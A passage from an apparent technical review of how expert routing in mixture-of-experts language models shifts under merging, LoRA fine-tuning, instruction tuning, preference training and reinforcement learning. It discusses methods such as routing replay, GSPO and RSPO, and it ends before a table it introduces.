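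These percentages separate the effects of the input and the router only within a single layer. If a change to the router in layer 4 alters the hidden state that reaches layer 10, the method counts any resulting change in layer 10's routing as an effect of the input. The table therefore doesn't show that freezing every router would have prevented only 1% or 2% of the changes. Merging also differs from training because it blends weights that several separate runs have already produced. Still, the fine-tuning that produced the specialists had changed the routing considerably, since their expert selections differed more from those of their shared base model than from those of the merged models. Wang, Gu and colleagues do not report how much of that earlier change came from inputs and how much from routers.

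The new routing was also not clearly worse. When Wang, Gu and colleagues imposed the specialists' routing selections and weights on the merged models, accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not reliably change in any setting they tested.

### LoRA with a frozen router

Wang, Li and Li (2026) ran a test closer to ordinary practice in *Exploiting Structural Memorization for Expert Pathway Recovery in Distributed Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small low-rank matrices whose product is added to those weights. They froze the router throughout and applied LoRA to the attention matrices, the experts' matrices, or both.

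Wang, Li and Li compared each expert's load before and after fine-tuning in two models. They fine-tuned Mixtral, which has 32 layers, on CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming examples, and OLMoE on MedGuide, a collection of 37,000 clinical guidelines. Each run lasted one epoch and used the same learning rate, a LoRA rank of 8 and 4-bit model weights.

Loads changed in every version, most when only the attention matrices were trained and least when only the experts were. When the attention matrices were trained, alone or with the experts, the changes were concentrated in the first four and last eight layers of Mixtral and the first three and last five of OLMoE. When only the experts were trained, the changes were spread more evenly, though slightly larger in later layers.

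Part of this is explained by the order of steps in a layer, where attention runs before the router and the experts run after it. Training attention therefore changes the input to the first router, while the effects of training the experts can build up only in later layers. The small effect of expert training is more surprising because the experts-only version trained many more parameters, since each layer of OLMoE has 64 experts and only one attention block. However, each expert processes only some of the tokens, and the three versions may have learned different amounts from the same data, so a smaller change in routing might partly reflect a smaller change in the model.

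Wang, Li and Li attribute the larger effect of attention training to a cascade, in which each altered hidden state disrupts routing in later layers. That explains why late layers change, but the middle layers changed less than the early ones, and a simple cascade should make them change more. The middle routers may have wider margins, or the hidden-state shifts may fall mostly in directions that don't affect which experts they select. The analysis includes neither the margins nor the directions, so the cause remains unknown.

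Several features of the study limit how far its results generalize. It trained each model on a different dataset, so differences between Mixtral and OLMoE could come from the architecture or the text. It shows the sizes of the changes mainly in heat maps and plots, with few numbers to compare against Moonlight's total variation distance of 0.320. It has no version with a trainable router, so the results don't show how much change freezing prevented. It compares only expert loads, so the expert selections may have changed far more.

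Quantizing the weights to 4 bits also changes routing. In OLMoE, quantization alone replaced about half an expert per token on average. The set-up implies that the models were in 4-bit form both before and after fine-tuning, in which case this effect should largely cancel out of the comparison. However, the same training might change routing by a different amount at full precision.

### How a balancing loss acts through hidden states

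Freezing the router also doesn't turn off a load-balancing loss. Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2024) came across this in *Dynamic Data Mixing Maximizes Instruction Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts*, while studying how to combine instruction datasets. Their method counts how many tokens from each dataset go to each expert in the last layer, then samples more from datasets whose expert loads differ from the rest. They tested it on MoLM and LLaMA-MoE, using 20,000 examples from each of four datasets, which covered dialogues, general tasks, mathematics and code. They kept the routers frozen for all 2,000 training steps.

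Zhu and colleagues worried that this sampling rule might make the experts less specialized. In LLaMA-MoE, which selects two experts per token, they tracked the distance between the datasets' expert loads and how unevenly each dataset used the experts. Both should fall if specialization weakens. Specialization did shift during instruction tuning, but they attribute this to the balancing loss rather than their sampling. When they removed the loss, the experts ended up more specialized.

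Their loss penalizes uneven use with the squared coefficient of variation, where CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bal}}=\text{CV}(G)^2+\text{CV}(O)^2$$

G holds each expert's total routing score over a dataset, and O holds the number of tokens each expert received. Only the scores in G have a gradient. Each score depends on both the router's rows and the hidden state. Freezing the router stops the optimizer from updating the rows, but the gradient still passes through them to the hidden state, and from there to every trainable weight that helped produce it. The attention layers and earlier experts can then learn to produce hidden states that the fixed router spreads more evenly across experts.

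The calculation is easiest to follow with the more common balancing loss from the first section. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, derive its gradient with respect to a token's logits. Applying the chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to the hidden state:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{LB}}{\partial r_i}\;\propto\;p_i\Big(f_i-\sum_j p_j f_j\Big),\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{LB}}{\partial h}=\sum_i\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{LB}}{\partial r_i}\,w_i$$

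Here p_i is the token's routing probability for expert i, and f_i is that expert's share of all assignments in the batch. The sum over j is the average load of the experts, weighted by this token's probabilities. If the logits could change freely, training would lower them for experts whose load is above that average and raise them for experts below it. With a frozen router, the logits can change only through changes in the hidden state.

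In the toy layer, suppose the four experts receive 45%, 35%, 15% and 5% of the assignments. Up to a constant, the gradient with respect to the hidden state is (0.050, 0.031), so a training step lowers both components of the hidden state, the first more than the second. For a step of unit size, the busiest expert's logit falls by 0.081, the second's by 0.050 and the third's by 0.015, so the second expert's lead over the third shrinks. After enough such steps, the less used third expert replaces the second, although no row of the router has changed.

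Zhu and colleagues show the effect on expert use only in plots and only for LLaMA-MoE, so its size is hard to judge. The mechanism is more certain, because on a fixed text, a frozen router without random noise can change its selections only if its inputs change. The balancing loss pushes towards equal loads regardless of the base model's loads, so re-applying it during fine-tuning is not the same as keeping the routing close to the base model's.

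LLaMA-MoE scored higher with the balancing loss despite weaker specialization, averaging 30.78 on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks compared with 29.38 without it. Training the gate as well lowered the average to 28.78, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign that instruction tuning can break routing learned in pretraining. However, their "frozen gate" also includes the gate projections, which are weight matrices inside the experts, so unfreezing it changed more than the router. *DR-LoRA* (2026) reports the opposite effect for OLMoE with plain LoRA, where training the router raised the average over three benchmarks from 20.1 to 21.1.

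### Training only the router

The opposite experiment keeps the hidden states fixed and changes only the router. Yoon and colleagues did this with Expert Preference Optimization (EPO), which updates only the last layer's router, less than 0.001% of the model's parameters. There are no later routers for this update to affect. On a fixed text, the last router receives the same inputs as before, so its scores change only by Δw·h.

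EPO is meant to fill a gap in ordinary training, where the prediction loss depends only on the experts that ran and so gives no information about whether others would have done better. To test this, Yoon and colleagues took correct solutions to hard mathematics problems. For each token, they sampled 32 alternative sets of experts, each the same size as the router's selection, with some randomness from the 32 highest-scoring experts. They ran each alternative and compared the probability the model gave to the next token of the correct solution with the probability it gave under the router's selection.

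The choice of experts hardly mattered for most tokens, but in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 6.9% of tokens were "fragile", meaning that the alternatives gave the correct next token an average probability of 50% or less. For these tokens, the router's selection gave the correct token a probability of 40.2%, compared with 60.6% for the best of the 32 sampled alternatives. The router's selection was better than all 32 only 0.8% of the time. Picking the best of 32 samples after the fact always favors the alternatives, and Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate the room for improvement where the correct token was itself a product of chance.

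EPO turns these comparisons into training data. For each token with a prediction loss above 0.1, it samples alternative selections of experts and runs them. If the best one has a lower loss than the router's current selection, EPO trains the router toward it, using an objective adapted from the preference-training method DPO. Experts in both selections cancel out of the objective, so the update raises the scores of experts found only in the better selection and lowers the scores of those found only in the worse one. The objective gives more weight to larger improvements in loss.

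Yoon and colleagues applied EPO to Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B, using about 2,200 correct solutions for each model. GPT-OSS-20B is an open model from OpenAI that selects four of 32 experts. Both models had already been through post-training, so the experiment measures change from the released models, not the base models. The team then tested the models on 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions and 30 from HMMT 2025, generating 160 answers to each problem. They scored the models with pass@K, the chance that at least one of K sampled answers is correct.

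The scores rose slightly at most values of K for both models on both competitions. The 95% confidence bands of the original and updated models were separate at only some values of K, and they account for random variation in the answers but not for variation in the choice of problems or between training runs. Yoon and colleagues treat the result as a check that routing can be improved without retraining any expert, and do not claim that EPO is a practical way to improve a model.

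Their breakdown of where the gain came from, which appears to cover Qwen3 on the two competitions, is mixed. When they kept the original model's solutions and replaced only the router, the router made the best available selection on 1.9% of fragile tokens, up from 0.6%. But the average probability of the correct next token on fragile tokens fell from 37.5% to 35.0%. It rose to 39.0% only when the updated model wrote its own solutions. The sets of fragile tokens differ slightly between these conditions, so the averages are not strictly comparable, but they give little support to the idea that EPO simply learned to choose better experts for hard tokens.

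EPO does not change what each expert computes, but it can change an expert's causal role in the model's answers by changing how often the expert runs and how much weight its output gets. For the same text, it also does not change routing in the earlier layers.

Training routers in several layers changes the hidden states that later routers receive, even on a fixed text. Wang, Gu and colleagues adjusted selected router rows in the last five layers of merged OLMoE and Qwen3 models and froze everything else. In the first of those layers, the hidden states were unchanged, so the shift in the router logits came entirely from the new rows. By the last layer, the typical contribution from changed hidden states was 0.38 to 0.86 times as large as the direct contribution from the new rows. The adjustments did not reliably improve performance, and average benchmark scores changed by between −0.06 and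 +0.14 percentage points.

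## Routing after instruction tuning and preference training

Researchers can follow a base model checkpoint by checkpoint through SFT and preference training in two open model families, OLMoE and Instella. SFT changed how much each expert contributes, modestly in OLMoE and more in Instella, and preference training then changed it very little. These results describe totals for each expert, and the evidence on released models does not establish how many individual tokens kept their experts.

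### Expert loads in OLMoE

Muennighoff and colleagues pretrained OLMoE with a load-balancing loss but dropped it for SFT and DPO. Their pretraining experiments had shown that a model trained without this loss can leave most of its experts unused, so they checked whether fine-tuning had the same effect. They calculated the loss on four kinds of text before and after SFT, using it only to measure balance. With eight experts per token, perfectly even loads would give a value of 8, assuming the published figures are averages over layers. Higher values mean that a few experts process a larger share of the tokens.

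| Text | Base model | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT data | 12.22 | 12.16 |
| GitHub code | 13.85 | 14.85 |
| Wikipedia | 14.48 | 14.24 |
| C4 web text | 9.09 | 9.13 |

The experts stayed in use. Loads became slightly more even on the SFT data and hardly changed on web text, but on code the excess over 8 grew by about 17%, from 5.85 to 6.85. Roughly a quarter of the SFT examples were programming tasks, so training may have concentrated code on the experts it already used most. The loss can't confirm this, because it would stay the same if two experts swapped roles.

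Muennighoff and colleagues also plotted expert loads in several layers of the base, SFT and DPO models, using their instruction data, and judged that the distribution stayed about the same. They suggest this is because the routing of certain tokens to experts settles early in pretraining. That is plausible, but stable loads are only weak evidence for it.

Dropping the balancing loss also gave slightly better models. After SFT, the average over seven benchmarks was 54.0 without the loss and 52.8 with it. After DPO, the average was 57.7 without it and 57.1 with it. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite for LLaMA-MoE. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, rose from 3.0 to 40.5 with SFT, so large gains in performance evidently don't require a large shift in expert loads.

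### A score for neurons and experts

Zhou and colleagues also looked inside the experts. An expert is a small network that turns the hidden state into a list of numbers (1,024 in OLMoE) and combines them into its output. Each position in the list is a neuron. A neuron's activation is its number for a given token, and its output vector is what it adds to the expert's output per unit of activation.

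Their score for neuron i in expert e combines three quantities:

$$I_i^e=\lVert w_i^e\rVert\,\sqrt{\sum_t\big(p^e(t)\,a_i^e(t)\big)^2}$$

Here p^e(t) is the routing weight of expert e for token t, which is zero if the router did not select that expert. Neuron i in the expert has activation a_i^e(t) and an output vector of length ‖w_i^e‖. An expert's importance is the sum of its neurons' importance.

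Suppose a neuron has an output vector of length 0.5. Its expert receives one token with a routing weight of 0.3 and an activation of 2, and another with a weight of 0.1 and an activation of 1. The neuron's importance is 0.5 × √(0.36 + 0.01), or about 0.30. If training sends the first token to another expert, the importance falls to 0.05. If it moves only the second token, the importance stays at about 0.30, because squaring makes tokens with small routing weights contribute very little.

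The score therefore mixes routing drift with expert drift, because training can change the routing weights, the activations or the output vectors.

Neurons with high scores matter to the model's performance. In an instruction-tuned OLMoE, Zhou and colleagues disabled the tenth of neurons in each layer that scored highest for mathematics, and the GSM8K score fell from 68.2 to zero. The score was about 54 when they disabled a random tenth instead, and 69.5 when they disabled the tenth with the lowest scores across domains.

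### SFT changes more than preference training

Zhou and colleagues ran the same documents through successive checkpoints to track how the scores changed during training. They used 64 documents from each of 11 domains, such as code, medicine and law, as plain text without a chat template. For each domain and layer, they ranked all the experts by importance and did the same for all the neurons. They then compared the rankings across checkpoints using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The table gives medians over domains and layers.

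| Model | Checkpoints compared | Experts | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | Successive pretraining checkpoints | 0.990 | 0.939 |
| OpenMoE | Successive pretraining checkpoints | 0.916 | 0.842 |
| OLMoE | Base to SFT | 0.989 | 0.972 |
| OLMoE | SFT to DPO | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| OLMoE | DPO to Instruct | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Instella | Base to SFT | 0.915 | 0.853 |
| Instella | SFT to DPO | 0.999 | 0.999 |
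| Instella | DPO to Think | 0.999 | 0.998 |

Instella selects six of 64 experts per token in each of 26 layers. The post-trained OLMoE models come from a January 2025 release that used a newer recipe than the original. The final step of that recipe, from the DPO model to the Instruct model, is reinforcement learning. Comparing those two models can't show how much routing fluctuates from one update to the next during that step.

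Zhou and colleagues conclude that post-training largely preserves the neuron rankings, which holds well for preference training but less well for SFT. Their combined post-training medians, about 0.997 for neurons in both families, support the conclusion, but two of the three steps they combine come after SFT. In Instella, SFT alone lowered the neuron correlation to 0.853. The two preceding phases of Instella's training changed the ranking less, with mean correlations of 0.917 and 0.930, compared with 0.849 for SFT. In the newer OLMoE, the mean neuron correlation was 0.986 after about 80 billion tokens of late pretraining and 0.970 after SFT.

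SFT also changed Instella differently from the two later steps. Zhou and colleagues split each change in importance into a part that moves between experts and a part that moves between neurons inside the same expert. The part inside experts was typically 57% of the total during SFT and about 71% in the two later steps. Those later changes were small and had little consistent direction. Their shifts inside experts correlated at only 0.15 to 0.18 between two samples of documents from the same domains.

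The reason preference training changes routing so little is unclear. OLMoE's original recipe used a tenth as many examples for preference training as for SFT. DPO also measures each answer's probability relative to its probability under the SFT model, which discourages large departures from that model. Either could explain the result, but Zhou and colleagues did not test these explanations.

A model's behaviour can change substantially even when the rankings change little. The newer OLMoE's GSM8K score rose from 55.7 after SFT to 64.6 after DPO and 72.4 after reinforcement learning, while every median correlation stayed above 0.997. Small adjustments across many weights may be enough to produce such gains, or the changes may be ones that rankings don't capture.

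Domain specialization also survived post-training. For each domain, Zhou and colleagues took the top 6.25% of neurons on each of two separate text samples and measured what share appeared in both sets. In Instella, this overlap rose from 64.2% to 67.8% with SFT, then changed by no more than a quarter of a percentage point. At every released stage, the overlap within a domain exceeded the overlap between domains by 48 to 49 percentage points. These figures measure how strongly neurons specialize at each checkpoint, so the specialized neurons could differ from one checkpoint to the next.

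### The comparison with pretraining

Between neighbouring pretraining checkpoints, the expert correlation was higher than the neuron correlation in 99% of OLMoE's comparisons and 76% of OpenMoE's. Some gap is expected because an expert's score is the sum of more than a thousand neurons, so fluctuations in individual neurons partly cancel.

Zhou and colleagues then looked for pairs of checkpoints in which the neurons changed but the routing apparently did not, with a total variation distance between expert loads of at most 0.05 and a neuron correlation below 0.90. Of 240 such cases in OLMoE, 209 met both conditions again on new documents, as did 22 of 27 in OpenMoE. They describe this as neurons reorganizing where routing barely moves, but their criterion shows only that the expert loads barely changed. Tokens could still have moved between experts, which would itself change which neurons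 fire.

The contrast between experts and neurons also weakens over longer periods. From 20 billion to five trillion tokens of OLMoE's pretraining, the mean correlation was 0.337 for neurons and 0.433 for experts. In OpenMoE it was 0.450 for neurons and 0.526 for experts. Expert rankings change little from one checkpoint to the next, but they change a lot over a whole run.

The first two rows of the table are also not a fair comparison for the rest. Neighbouring OLMoE checkpoints are on average about 150 billion tokens apart, far more text than an SFT run uses. The pretraining checkpoints come from the original OLMoE, while the post-trained ones come from the newer release. OpenMoE has no post-training rows and Instella has only a few earlier checkpoints, so neither provides a better comparison.

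### Why a stable ranking does not fix each token's experts

An expert's importance, like its load, is a total over thousands of tokens, so it can stay the same when experts exchange tokens. SFT could even send every token to different experts without changing the importance ranking, as long as each expert kept the same load, spread of routing weights and activation strength.

Even when no exchanges cancel out, a ranking can hide changes in routing because it shows a change only when one expert overtakes another. The importance score also gives little weight to experts near the selection cutoff, while top-k overlap counts their replacement in full.

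Instella offers some evidence of this. Zhou and colleagues also ranked its experts by load, the number of tokens each received regardless of routing weight. The mean correlation between the base and SFT rankings was 0.788 for load and 0.908 for importance, so SFT changed the load rankings considerably more. This would happen if many of the changed selections had low weights, but Zhou and colleagues do not report those weights, so this explanation is a guess.

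A ranking can also overstate change, because moving a few tokens can reorder many experts when their loads are nearly equal. OpenMoE's load rankings at 200 billion and 1.1 trillion training tokens had a mean correlation of only 0.190. The low correlation may reflect drift that Xue and colleagues missed in the two tokens they plotted, or only small shifts among evenly loaded experts.

A complete reshuffle of tokens among experts is unlikely in OLMoE. The expert rankings held in each of the 11 domains separately, so tokens can't have moved in large numbers between, say, experts that favour code and experts that favour medicine. The neuron rankings are further evidence, because which neurons matter depends heavily on the text. In Zhou and colleagues' six models, the most important neurons overlapped by 58–74% between samples from the same domain but by only 15–24% between domains. A neuron correlation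 of 0.972 would be surprising if SFT had given OLMoE's experts very different tokens. Instella's correlation was 0.853, so more of its tokens could have moved.

These results don't conflict with the overlap of 0.469 that Lee and colleagues measured after fine-tuning Moonlight on mathematics, because the model, the training data and the measure all differ.

### Instruction-specific neurons and experts in Qwen1.5-MoE

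Results from a third released model, tested on shorter texts, are similar. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts*, compared the base and chat versions of Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, whose routers select four of 60 experts for each token. They tested SPARCOM, their method for finding the neurons and experts that respond to particular instructions, on 1,200 instructions split equally among classification, code, general questions, text generation, mathematics and summarization. Half of the instructions came from public datasets and half from another language model.

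For each instruction, Zhang and colleagues recorded how often each expert in each layer ran, which gave one list of frequencies per model. They calculated the Pearson correlation between the base model's list and the chat model's. The average correlation in each of the six categories was between 0.91 and 0.94, and they concluded that fine-tuning did not significantly change the model's reliance on different experts.

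This measure is closer to token-level routing than expert loads over a large text sample are, because exchanges have less room to cancel out in a short instruction. For a one-token text, a correlation of 0.91 would correspond to a top-k overlap of about 0.92. However, most of the instructions are at least a sentence long, and over several tokens a high correlation does not guarantee a high overlap.

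They also listed the five busiest experts for each category, and 25 of the 30 entries were the same before and after fine-tuning. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the lists appear to add together the counts of unrelated experts that have the same number in different layers.

The neurons seem to have changed much more. Zhang and colleagues called a neuron specific to an instruction if it was among the neurons that most often had a positive activation while the model read that instruction. They compared the base and chat models' sets of these neurons using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

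| Instruction type | Expert frequencies (Pearson) | Neuron sets (Jaccard) |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Code | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| General questions | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Generation | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Summarization | 0.92 | 0.50 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that neurons inside the experts may have contributed more to the chat model's improvement than changes in expert use. The two columns can't show whether this is right, because they use different measures. A small change in frequency barely affects a correlation, but it can remove a neuron from a set defined by a cutoff. Jaccard similarity is also lower than simple overlap. If the two sets are the same size, a value of 0.44 means that they share 61% of their neurons, and 0.59 means 74%. Zhou and colleagues used one measure for both experts and neurons in OLMoE and found a much smaller difference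 in the same direction.

Dense models are a useful comparison for the neuron results because they have no router. Zhang and colleagues found Jaccard similarities of 0.51 to 0.62 for two sizes of LLaMA-2 and 0.38 to 0.43 for Mistral-7B. The values for Qwen1.5-MoE fall within the range of these dense models. In an MoE model, a neuron can also drop out of the set because the router stops selecting its expert, so large routing changes should have lowered the similarity. The similarity is apparently no lower, but the models differ in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence against large routing changes.

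The experiment also measures routing only on the instructions. Post-training mostly teaches a model how to answer, so routing could have changed more on the answers. The experiment also compares only the first and last checkpoints, so it can't separate the effects of different training stages.

### No token-level comparison of a large released model

None of these studies reports the top-k overlap between a base model and its SFT or preference-tuned versions. There appears to be no published token-level comparison of the base, SFT and preference-tuned checkpoints of a large released model.

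The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* recommends measuring routing drift separately in pretraining, SFT and reinforcement learning. OLMoE would be an easy model to start with, because its January 2025 release includes public base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints. Running the same tokens through all four would show how many expert selections each stage changed. Recording the router margins and routing weights would also show whether those changes mainly involved experts near the cutoff.

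## Routing during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning left the importance ranking of OLMoE's experts almost unchanged, and the ranking was just as stable during Instella's last training stage. Most research on routing in reinforcement learning instead examines changes from one update to the next, because these can make training collapse.

### The training loop and the importance ratio

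Reinforcement learning repeatedly has the model write answers (rollouts), scores them and updates the model. The scorer is often a program that checks the final result of a maths problem. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, the model writes several answers to each prompt. Training then makes the tokens of answers that score above the group's average more likely, and the tokens of those that score below it less likely.

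Writing answers is slow, so teams generate a large batch, split it into mini-batches and update the model after each one. From the second mini-batch onwards, an older version of the model wrote the answers. The importance ratio corrects for this:

$$w_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The numerator is the probability that the current model gives to token y_t, given the prompt x and the answer so far. The denominator is the probability that the version of the model that generated the answer gave to the same token. A token that has become twice as likely counts twice as much in the update.

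GRPO also clips the ratio to limit how much one batch can change the model. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets the limits at 0.8 and 1.27. A token stops contributing to the update once its ratio rises above 1.27 in a good answer or falls below 0.8 in a bad one.

### How a replaced expert changes the ratio

Suppose the four experts in the toy layer have logits of 2.0, 1.00, 0.99 and −1.0, so the second and third are almost tied. As in Qwen3, the softmax covers only the two selected experts. For simplicity, suppose also that this layer alone determines which of two possible tokens comes next. The first expert contributes 1 to the lead of the token the model wrote over the other, the second contributes 2, and the third contributes −1, each multiplied by the expert's routing weight.

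1. While writing the answer, the model selects experts 1 and 2 with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The token's lead is 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 2 = 1.27, which gives it a probability of 0.78.
2. An update lowers the second logit by 0.01 and raises the third by 0.01, so the third expert replaces the second.
3. The lead is now 0.73 × 1 − 0.27 × 1 = 0.46, and the probability is 0.61.
4. The importance ratio is 0.61/0.78, or 0.79.

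If the layer had kept its original two experts, the same update would have given a ratio of 0.9996. In a bad answer, a ratio of 0.79 is below the limit, so GRPO drops the token even though the router's scores have barely changed.

The toy experts disagree more than most real ones near the cutoff. When Sakthivel and colleagues imposed the 4-bit OLMoE's selections on the full-precision model, the average error hardly rose. But an answer can run to thousands of tokens, each passing through dozens of routers, so large effects will occur often even if a single routing decision rarely causes one. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the effect of routing changes by adding random noise to the router logits of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base while keeping its weights and the text fixed. With more noise, the token that had been most likely fell further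 down the ranking, and the 20 most likely tokens changed more.

A few extreme ratios can do disproportionate damage because the reward belongs to the whole answer. The exact correction for an answer is the product of its token ratios, while GRPO and similar algorithms handle each token separately. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the Qwen team justifies this as an approximation. If each ratio is 1 + δ_t, then

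$$\prod_t(1+\delta_t)\approx 1+\sum_t\delta_t$$

The approximation works only while the δ_t are small. If ten tokens each have a ratio of 0.79, the product is 0.09, but the approximation gives −1.1, and a probability ratio can't be negative.

### Different software and a changed model

Teams usually generate answers with one program, the inference engine, and train with another. Zheng, Lin and colleagues therefore split the ratio in two, writing μ for probabilities from the inference engine and π for those from the training engine:

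$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)}\times\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}$$

The first factor compares the two engines when both run the same weights. The second, policy staleness, compares the current model with the one that generated the answer. A change in the set of selected experts can affect either factor.

The engines disagree because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. This order varies between engines, and even with batch size within one engine. In a dense model, the rounding differences slightly change the probabilities, but in an MoE model they can also change which expert the router selects when two experts have nearly equal scores.

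*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this by having Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 maths problems in one engine and then running the same text through the other. About 10% of routing decisions differed, where one decision is the choice of eight experts for one token in one layer. For 94% of tokens, the two engines selected different experts in at least one of the 48 layers. The divergence between the engines' token probabilities was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for the smaller dense model Qwen3-8B.

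The best-known figure comes from Zheng, Liu and colleagues, who found that in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, "roughly 10%" of the experts activated for the same answer changed after each gradient update. Taken literally, that is about 38 of the 384 expert selections made for each token.

The two 10% figures are not directly comparable, because Ma and colleagues counted a decision as changed if any of its eight experts differed, while the figure for updates counts individual experts. If usually only one of the eight differed, the engines disagreed on less than 2% of selected experts, and an update changed several times as many experts as switching engines did.

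Zheng, Liu and colleagues don't give a range for their figure or the stage of training it comes from, and it is not a constant. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PR²*, trained the same base model with GRPO, making two updates per batch. At the end of the run, 76.9% of the current model's routing decisions matched those of the version before the update, 19.6% differed by one expert, and the rest by two or more. At least 3.3% of the selected experts therefore changed, about a third of the figure from Zheng, Liu and colleagues. One reason may be that routing settles as training goes on. In *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the share of tokens whose routing stayed the same from one version to the next rose steadily during training.

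### Routing replay

Routing replay has two versions. Both record which experts processed each token and make the training engine use the same experts again, even if its own router would now select different ones.

- Vanilla routing replay (R2) records the experts that the old model selects in the training engine. The expert set then stays fixed while the model is updated, which reduces policy staleness.
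- Rollout routing replay (R3), introduced by Ma and colleagues, records the experts that the inference engine used to write the answer. This also removes the disagreement between the engines over which experts to run.

In R3, only the selection comes from the record. If I_i is 1 for a recorded expert and 0 for any other, the routing weight of expert i is

$$g_i=\frac{I_i\,e^{s_i}}{\sum_j I_j\,e^{s_j}}$$

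The logits s_i come from the current router, so the router can still learn how heavily to weight the recorded experts. When Ma and colleagues replayed the inference engine's selections, the divergence between the engines fell from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the dense model's value.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues compared the two versions on a model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, training on 4,096 maths problems and testing on 90 competition problems. Their inference engine ran at lower precision than their training engine, which widened the gap between the two. With one update per batch, R3 gave no improvement. With two or four updates, training without replay collapsed early. R2 did better than R3 at two updates per batch, but at four and eight R3 did better and R2 could not keep training stable.

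Zheng, Lin and colleagues explain this pattern as a trade-off. Replay keeps the ratios close to 1, but it optimizes a model with forced routing instead of the model that people will use. R2 does not alter the routing in the first mini-batch, because the model has not yet changed, while R3 alters it from the start. The benefit therefore outweighs the distortion only when answers are stale. Ma and colleagues, however, reported gains with one update per batch. Zheng, Lin and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Ma and colleagues used shorter runs, of at most 180 steps, and higher inference precision.

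### What replay leaves untrained

Suppose the toy layer used experts 1 and 2 to write an answer, but its router would now select 1 and 3. Replay trains expert 2 on that token, while expert 3 and its router logit get no direct gradient from it. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, derive the gradient of the loss L with respect to a router logit when the selected set S is fixed:

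$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}=\begin{cases}g_j\left(a_j-\sum_{e\in S}g_e a_e\right) & j\in S\\[2pt] 0 & j\notin S\end{cases}$$

Here a_j measures how the loss would change if the layer's output moved in the direction of expert j's output. Training raises an expert's logit when its output lowers the loss more than the weighted average of the selected experts does. An expert outside the replayed set for a token gets zero gradient from that token, though it can still learn from other tokens.

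Whether this is a flaw depends on which experts should be trained on an answer. Ma and colleagues consider it an advantage, because the experts that produced the answer get the gradient and uninvolved ones don't add noise. Jin and colleagues consider replay biased relative to the gradient under the current router's own selections. The choice also matters for expert drift, because replay affects which experts' weights change. This effect may not appear in the importance ratio. If two experts give the same output for a token, swapping them leaves every probability unchanged but sends the gradient to different weights.

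### Ways to avoid replay

Zheng, Liu and colleagues originally trained with R2 and found that GRPO did not converge properly without it. They then replaced GRPO with GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), which uses a single ratio for the whole answer:

$$s=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

GSPO's ratio for an answer is the geometric mean of its token ratios. If one token in a 1,000-token answer has a ratio of 0.79 and the rest stay at 1, the mean falls only to 0.9998. But GSPO's clipping limits are narrow, at 0.9997 and 1.0004, so two such tokens would cross the lower limit unless other ratios rose to offset them. GSPO must therefore rely partly on increases and decreases cancelling out. It clipped a share of tokens about a hundred times larger than GRPO's but still learned faster. In a test by Ma and colleagues with eight updates per batch,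 GRPO collapsed at step 120 and GSPO did not. GSPO's best average on four maths benchmarks was 66.8, compared with 48.8 for GRPO.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues argue that GSPO leaves the routing change itself untouched. Their method, RSPO, measures the change for each token with a router-shift ratio:

$$\gamma_t=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{LK}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\log r^{(\ell)}_{\text{new}}(e_k)-\log r^{(\ell)}_{\text{old}}(e_k)\right|\right)$$

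L is the number of layers, and r is the router's score for each of the K experts that the old model selected. γ is 1 if the scores haven't changed and 0.5 if every score has halved. RSPO multiplies the token's importance ratio by γ, so tokens whose routing has shifted a lot count for less. A floor on γ stops any token from losing all its influence.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, RSPO averaged 77.1 over five maths benchmarks, compared with 76.4 for GSPO, 71.5 for GRPO and 74.2 for the model before this training. RSPO's 0.7-point lead over GSPO is small, especially since four of the five scores come from a single answer per problem. The diagnosis of training collapse may matter more than the method. In the 2026 version of the paper, Zhang, Wu and colleagues report that volatile importance ratios and bursts of clipping consistently came before a collapse.

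Dong and colleagues keep replay but try to record routes that will still suit the model after the next updates. Their method, PR², adds a small predictor to each router. While the old model records its routes, the predictor adjusts the logits before top-k selection, and training replays the adjusted selection. The predictor learns by comparing its adjusted probabilities with those of the updated router. The table shows average accuracy on four maths competitions for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base.

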